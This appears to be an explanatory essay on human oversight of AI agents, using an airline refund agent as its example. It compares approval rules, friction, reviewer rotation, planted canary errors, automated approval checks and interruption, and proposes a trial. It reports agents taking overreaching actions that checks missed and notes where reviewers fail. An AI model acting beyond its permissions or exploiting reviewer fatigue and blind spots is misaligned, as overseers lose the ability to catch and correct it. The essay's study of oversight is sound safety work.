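The share of harmful actions that human approval stops is

c × h,

where c is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer and h is the share of those that she recognises. Asking for approval more often raises c, but it can lower h. Suppose the airline's present rule sends a tenth of all calls to reviewers, including 90% of the harmful ones, and the overworked reviewers recognise half of those. They stop 45%. If a narrower rule sends only 2% of calls, including 80% of the harmful ones, and the rested reviewers recognise three quarters, they stop 60%. The work also falls from 200 minutes an hour to 40. These numbers are invented, and the narrower rule would do worse if it missed most of the harmful calls. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work and present the changes together, which could help a reviewer notice that it misreads the same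 clause each time.

Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before she agrees. For example, the clerk could look up the fare and enter the refund she considers due before the screen shows the agent's figure. If she entered 240, the agent's 420 would stand out. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which Mitchell and colleagues cite, steps that forced people to think reduced their overreliance on AI advice. The participants were making decisions with AI advice, not supervising agents. There are signs that users dislike systems with such steps, and the steps also take time. If each approval took three minutes instead of two, the airline in the staffing example would need five reviewers working without a pause.

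Rotation and breaks are easier to introduce. Reviewers could switch tasks every hour, or decide some refunds without the agent, which would also keep their skills in use. Mitchell and colleagues support these measures with studies of vigilance and automated systems from 1996 to 2015, before today's agents existed. The findings on fatigue probably still apply, since people still tire, but the best shift length for approving refunds could be quite different.

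Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, test reviewers directly. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of threats into baggage X-rays to measure screeners' performance. The airline could add one invented refund with a known mistake to every 100 requests, and have software block that refund if a reviewer approved it. At 100 real requests an hour, this would produce about 8 planted errors in an eight-hour day and 100 in two and a half weeks. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100, the true rate at which they catch such errors would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The airline could give a reviewer who starts missing them a break or more training.

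Planting errors has drawbacks. Reviewers may learn to recognise the invented passengers, and if managers use the results to judge performance, reviewers have a reason to concentrate on passing the test. Reviewers also look harder when they know that errors are coming. That is useful for safety, but the airline can't assume that they would catch errors at the same rate if it stopped planting them.

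With automated approval, people no longer review low-risk requests. Claude Code's two-stage check missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions. Anthropic considers it a clear improvement for users who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully. Whether it catches more than the typical user would depends on how often that user misses such actions, which Anthropic doesn't report.

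The 52 actions hint at how to estimate it. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so separating the two groups would show how many a person stopped at the time. Even that would overstate how often employees catch such actions, because the collection leaves out those that nobody noticed.

Incentives can undo any of these measures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the agent's work and not have volume targets. A clerk whose bonus depends on how many refunds she clears has a reason to ignore the fare, even if the screen displays it clearly.

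### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. There is a good case for this, because the software determines when an approval request appears, and each request covers one action, often with little context. An experienced user who follows the work can decide what deserves attention based on what she has learned about where the agent goes wrong. Approving each step also becomes less practical as tasks get longer, while one well-timed interruption can stop a series of mistakes.

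An agent can help its overseers notice errors by asking them questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation, and an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

The usage data support this view less than they first appear to. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If their turns are also longer, they have more chances to interrupt each one, so the rate per turn could rise without any increase in vigilance. The developers in the interviews rarely watched at all. Anthropic also sells the agent, and customers may find it more useful if they face fewer prompts.

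Interrupting an agent suits work that people can inspect and undo. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because users can test and compare it before release. The airline would have to hold each refund long enough for someone to step in. It also shouldn't expect a new clerk to know when to step in just because an experienced programmer does.

### A trial of oversight

An experiment could compare the two methods. The airline would run its agent on a copy of the booking system and plant errors modelled on past failures, such as a wrong fare, a skipped identity check or a misread policy. It would randomly assign experienced clerks either to approve every action or to watch and interrupt. It would record how many errors each clerk stopped before they took effect, how many correct actions she stopped and how long she worked.

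If one method catches 60% of errors and the other 75%, about 150 planted errors in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five errors per clerk, each group needs 30 clerks, or a little over 40 if results from the same clerk are somewhat correlated (0.1). The airline should repeat the trial with novices and at a realistic pace, since a method that works at 10 requests an hour may fail at 100.

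Testing the skill-erosion argument would take longer. The airline could have a random half of the same clerks work without the agent one day a week for six months, then measure all the clerks again, both with the agent and on refunds they decide alone. If detection falls during a shift and recovers after a break, the clerks are tired. If it falls over the months but they still decide refunds well on their own, they have probably come to trust the agent too much. Mitchell and colleagues would be right about lost skill if the clerks also got worse at deciding refunds alone, and those who kept practising did not.
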